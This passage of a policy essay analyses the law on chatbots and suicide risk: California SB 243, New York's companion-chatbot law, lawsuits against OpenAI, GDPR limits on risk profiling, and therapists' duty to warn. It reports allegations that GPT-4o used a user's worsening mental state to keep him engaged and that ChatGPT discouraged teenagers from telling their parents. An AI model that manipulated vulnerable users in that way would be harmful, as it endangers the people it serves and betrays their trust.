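SB 243 doesn't require chatbots to remember earlier conversations, though companies may do more than the law requires. Operators must refer users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts, and a classifier that checks individual messages can look for that. Maya's questions about the dog, her sleep and the letter wouldn't trigger a referral. Operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, but this only requires timing the current session.

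Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law doesn't define. Krishnan and colleagues argue that rules like this are making it a legal requirement to distinguish passive distress from active planning. That would be a sensible policy, but SB 243 doesn't clearly require it, since the law has no severity levels and requires the same kind of referral for everyone. The law also sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

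From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, would also have required them to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought it up, and to have independent auditors check their compliance. The final law doesn't require the detection counts or the audits.

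The number of referrals is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose a service with a million weekly users runs the monitor from the earlier example and sends one referral for each person it flags in a week. The service would report about 589,000 referrals a year at 99% specificity and 122,000 at 99.9%. The less accurate version would make almost five times as many referrals but identify the same number of people at risk.

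### New York and later bills

New York's law took effect in November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A general chatbot is therefore more likely to fall outside New York's law than California's.

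A chatbot's memory helps bring it under New York's law, but the law doesn't require the company to use that memory for safety. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't define what counts as an expression or, beyond crisis referrals, what efforts are reasonable. A court might decide that a company acts unreasonably if its chatbot remembers a user's favourite recipes but ignores a suicidal message from the night before. That interpretation would create a duty to look across conversations, which the law doesn't explicitly impose.

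The New York penalties in the table come from the full text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to expressed suicidal ideation | Required | Required |
| Look across conversations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Tell a relative, doctor or the police | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who can sue under the law | People injured by a violation | The attorney general |
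| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day |

Later bills have focused on children. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026) analyses a Californian bill on children's safety with companion chatbots. The New York State Senate's bill *An act to amend the general business law* would stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Rules like these can make a chatbot safer for teenagers without requiring the company to estimate each teenager's risk.

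### When a flag becomes evidence

Lawsuits put more pressure on companies to monitor than the two statutes do. SB 243 leaves companies' other legal duties in place, so a company that shows every required helpline number can still be sued for negligence or for selling a defective product.

Plaintiffs can use a company's own monitoring as evidence that it knew about a danger. They argue that if its software flagged a user, the company knew or should have known that the user was at risk and should have taken reasonable steps to help. The flag counts alleged in the Raine case support this argument. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a related allegation about memory: that GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, collected intimate data about a user's worsening mental state and used it to keep him engaged instead of protecting him.

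A company can argue that a classifier's score isn't the same as an employee's knowledge, especially since about seven out of eight flags are wrong at a positive predictive value of 12%. Hundreds of flags make a stronger case against the company, even if they aren't independent, because at some point it could reasonably have asked a person to look. American law also doesn't generally require people to rescue strangers, although it makes exceptions for some relationships, such as a hospital's with its patient. Under product-liability law, however, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without knowing that a particular customer was in danger. Plaintiffs still have to show that the company's conduct caused the harm, and OpenAI disputes causation in the Raine case.

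This kind of liability could punish a company for improving safety. In a hypothetical example, a company without records fails to help 100 users who later harm themselves, and courts hold it liable in 2% of those cases. It then starts monitoring and keeping records, which reduces the cases to 70. But the records make negligence easier to prove, so courts now hold it liable in 5% of cases. The expected number of judgments against it rises from 2 to 3.5, even though fewer users harm themselves.

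Keeping no records wouldn't fully protect a company either, because a court can also ask what the company should have known. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by giving some legal protection to companies that follow a tested monitoring procedure and publish its error rates, but neither state's law does this.

According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, families who sued in California in November 2025 want the court to require ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert emergency contacts as soon as a user expresses suicidal ideation. An immediate alert would leave no time for human review, and the monitor described earlier, with 99% specificity, would send more than seven false alerts for every correct one.

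The private cases are still at an early stage. A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among the cases proposed for coordination in California. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. Lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases.

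A separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is proceeding in federal court. The judge refused to dismiss or pause it because the state cases would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

Courts can act faster when someone reports a danger to another person. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until 6 May, when the court would decide whether to issue a longer-term injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The woman who sued could name a specific person and request a specific remedy. A court would have much less basis for an order if it had only a risk score for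 a user who had threatened nobody.

### The states' suits

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states filed separately, but their lawsuits share lawyers and large passages of text. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that filing separately lets each state use its own consumer-fraud law (quoted in Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

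According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the lawsuits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. On this theory, OpenAI is at fault partly because its product did not match its promises. It could fix that by detecting danger better or by promising less.

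The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026). If OpenAI responded by keeping a longer record of each teenager's distress, it might weaken the states' first complaint but strengthen the one about data.

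OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The Associated Press notes that the allegations may all predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. The states doubt that this version is any less dangerous.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent and that OpenAI misled them about privacy. Human review protects Daniel from a mistaken alert to his sister, but it could also make him a member of the proposed class.

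### What European law restricts

In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to look for signs of suicide risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Processing includes automated reading as well as storage. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

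The ban also covers inferences. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies, the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for medicine were health data even if the medicine was only probably for the customer. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that sensitive information is protected whether or not it is correct. A false risk score for Daniel would therefore probably be health data, just like a correct one for Maya.

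The simplest exception is explicit consent. Maya could agree at sign-up to let the company compare her conversations for signs of risk, and she could withdraw that consent later. Accepting the general terms of service wouldn't count as explicit consent.

The exceptions that don't rely on consent are harder to use. One allows processing to protect somebody's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Another covers processing for medical care, under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy. A third covers processing for a substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for it. Britain, which kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has such a provision for protecting adults at risk. It applies only under strict conditions, including that the adult's care needs leave them unable to protect themselves.

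The GDPR also regulates profiling, which includes using automated analysis to predict someone's health or behaviour. A user-level risk score fits this definition. Profiling is legal in itself, but people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision relies on health data, the company needs explicit consent or a public-interest law.

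Showing a user a helpline number is unlikely to count as a significant effect, while sending the police probably would. This rule doesn't apply if a reviewer approves each alert and has real power to reject it. A company can't avoid the rule just by passing a score to someone else to act on. In a 2023 case about credit ratings, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

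The EU's AI Act adds little here. Its emotion recognition rules apply to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so they don't cover a program that reads only the content of messages.

### Facebook's European exception

These restrictions can affect where companies offer suicide-detection tools. In 2017, Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos in which people seemed to be thinking of suicide. Reviewers checked them and, in the most serious cases, contacted emergency services. Facebook planned to offer the tool worldwide except in the EU, where the GDPR was about to take effect. The company made this decision itself, without a court ruling against the tool.

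In November 2020, Facebook introduced part of the system in the EU. The software could now find posts that broke Facebook's rules on suicide and self-harm, then hide or remove them. But it still didn't send them to reviewers who could get help for the person, which it did outside the EU. A post from someone in the EU who needed help could therefore be hidden or removed without anyone checking on them, unless another user reported it. A privacy rule with this effect protects people from unwanted intervention but may also leave them more isolated.

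American law restricts companies much less. The health-privacy law HIPAA doesn't cover what a user tells a general chatbot on a personal account, even if the subject is medical. It might cover the same chatbot if a hospital provided it to patients. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that break their privacy promises, as it did with BetterHelp. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers by algorithm, and it requires consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary for a service the user has requested.

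### Why a chatbot isn't in a therapist's position

Supporters of compulsory alerts often point out that therapists sometimes have to break confidentiality. The best-known case is *Tarasoff*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1976. A patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go, but nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person.

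The duty to warn in *Tarasoff* concerned danger to another person. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend that duty to a patient's suicide, but accepted that a psychiatrist could be liable for failing to treat the patient with proper care. Rules differ between states, but therapists generally have to respond to a suicidal patient and are expected to remember earlier sessions. The law more often permits them to tell the family than requires them to. A law that forced chatbot companies to alert relatives could therefore require more of them than is required of many therapists.

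The comparison also fails in other ways. A therapist has agreed to treat a particular person, can question them face to face and has perhaps a few dozen patients, many at higher risk than the average chatbot user. A company may not know a user's real name. Courts also protect much of what patients tell their therapists, but the copyright case against OpenAI showed that chatbot conversations have no such protection. If lawmakers copied only the therapist's duty to warn, chatbot users would face the same disclosures as patients without the confidentiality that patients otherwise have.

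### Maya in Dublin

Maya's case can illustrate how the two sets of rules interact. Suppose she lives in Dublin and, in a fourth conversation, asks the chatbot how to make sure her sister can get into her bank account after Sunday. Her question, together with the dog, the sleepless nights and the letter, suggests she is planning suicide, though she might only be going abroad.

If she lived in California, SB 243 wouldn't require a referral because she doesn't express suicidal ideation in any of the four conversations. The company could choose to link the conversations and assess them together. If it did, concluded that she was at high risk and then did nothing, her family would have strong evidence in any later lawsuit. Her family would have to argue that the company should have linked the conversations if it never did.

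If the user is in Dublin, the company needs an exception under the GDPR before it connects her chats to judge her mental state. Her permission for ordinary memory probably isn't enough, because letting a chatbot remember her dog is different from letting it estimate her suicide risk. If she has explicitly consented to safety monitoring, the chatbot can mention the pattern in her chats and ask whether she is thinking of ending her life. If she has also named a contact, a reviewer can decide whether to alert them.

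Without that consent, the chatbot can still reply naturally to her question by asking what is happening on Sunday. If she says she intends to end her life, the California rule would require a referral to a crisis service. In Dublin, her answer is health data, but offering the same referral is much easier to justify than building a risk score from a month of chats.

Calling an ambulance against a user's wishes is harder to justify under the vital-interests exception while she can still give or refuse consent. It is much easier to justify if she writes that she has already harmed herself and then stops replying, though the company would still need to know where she is.
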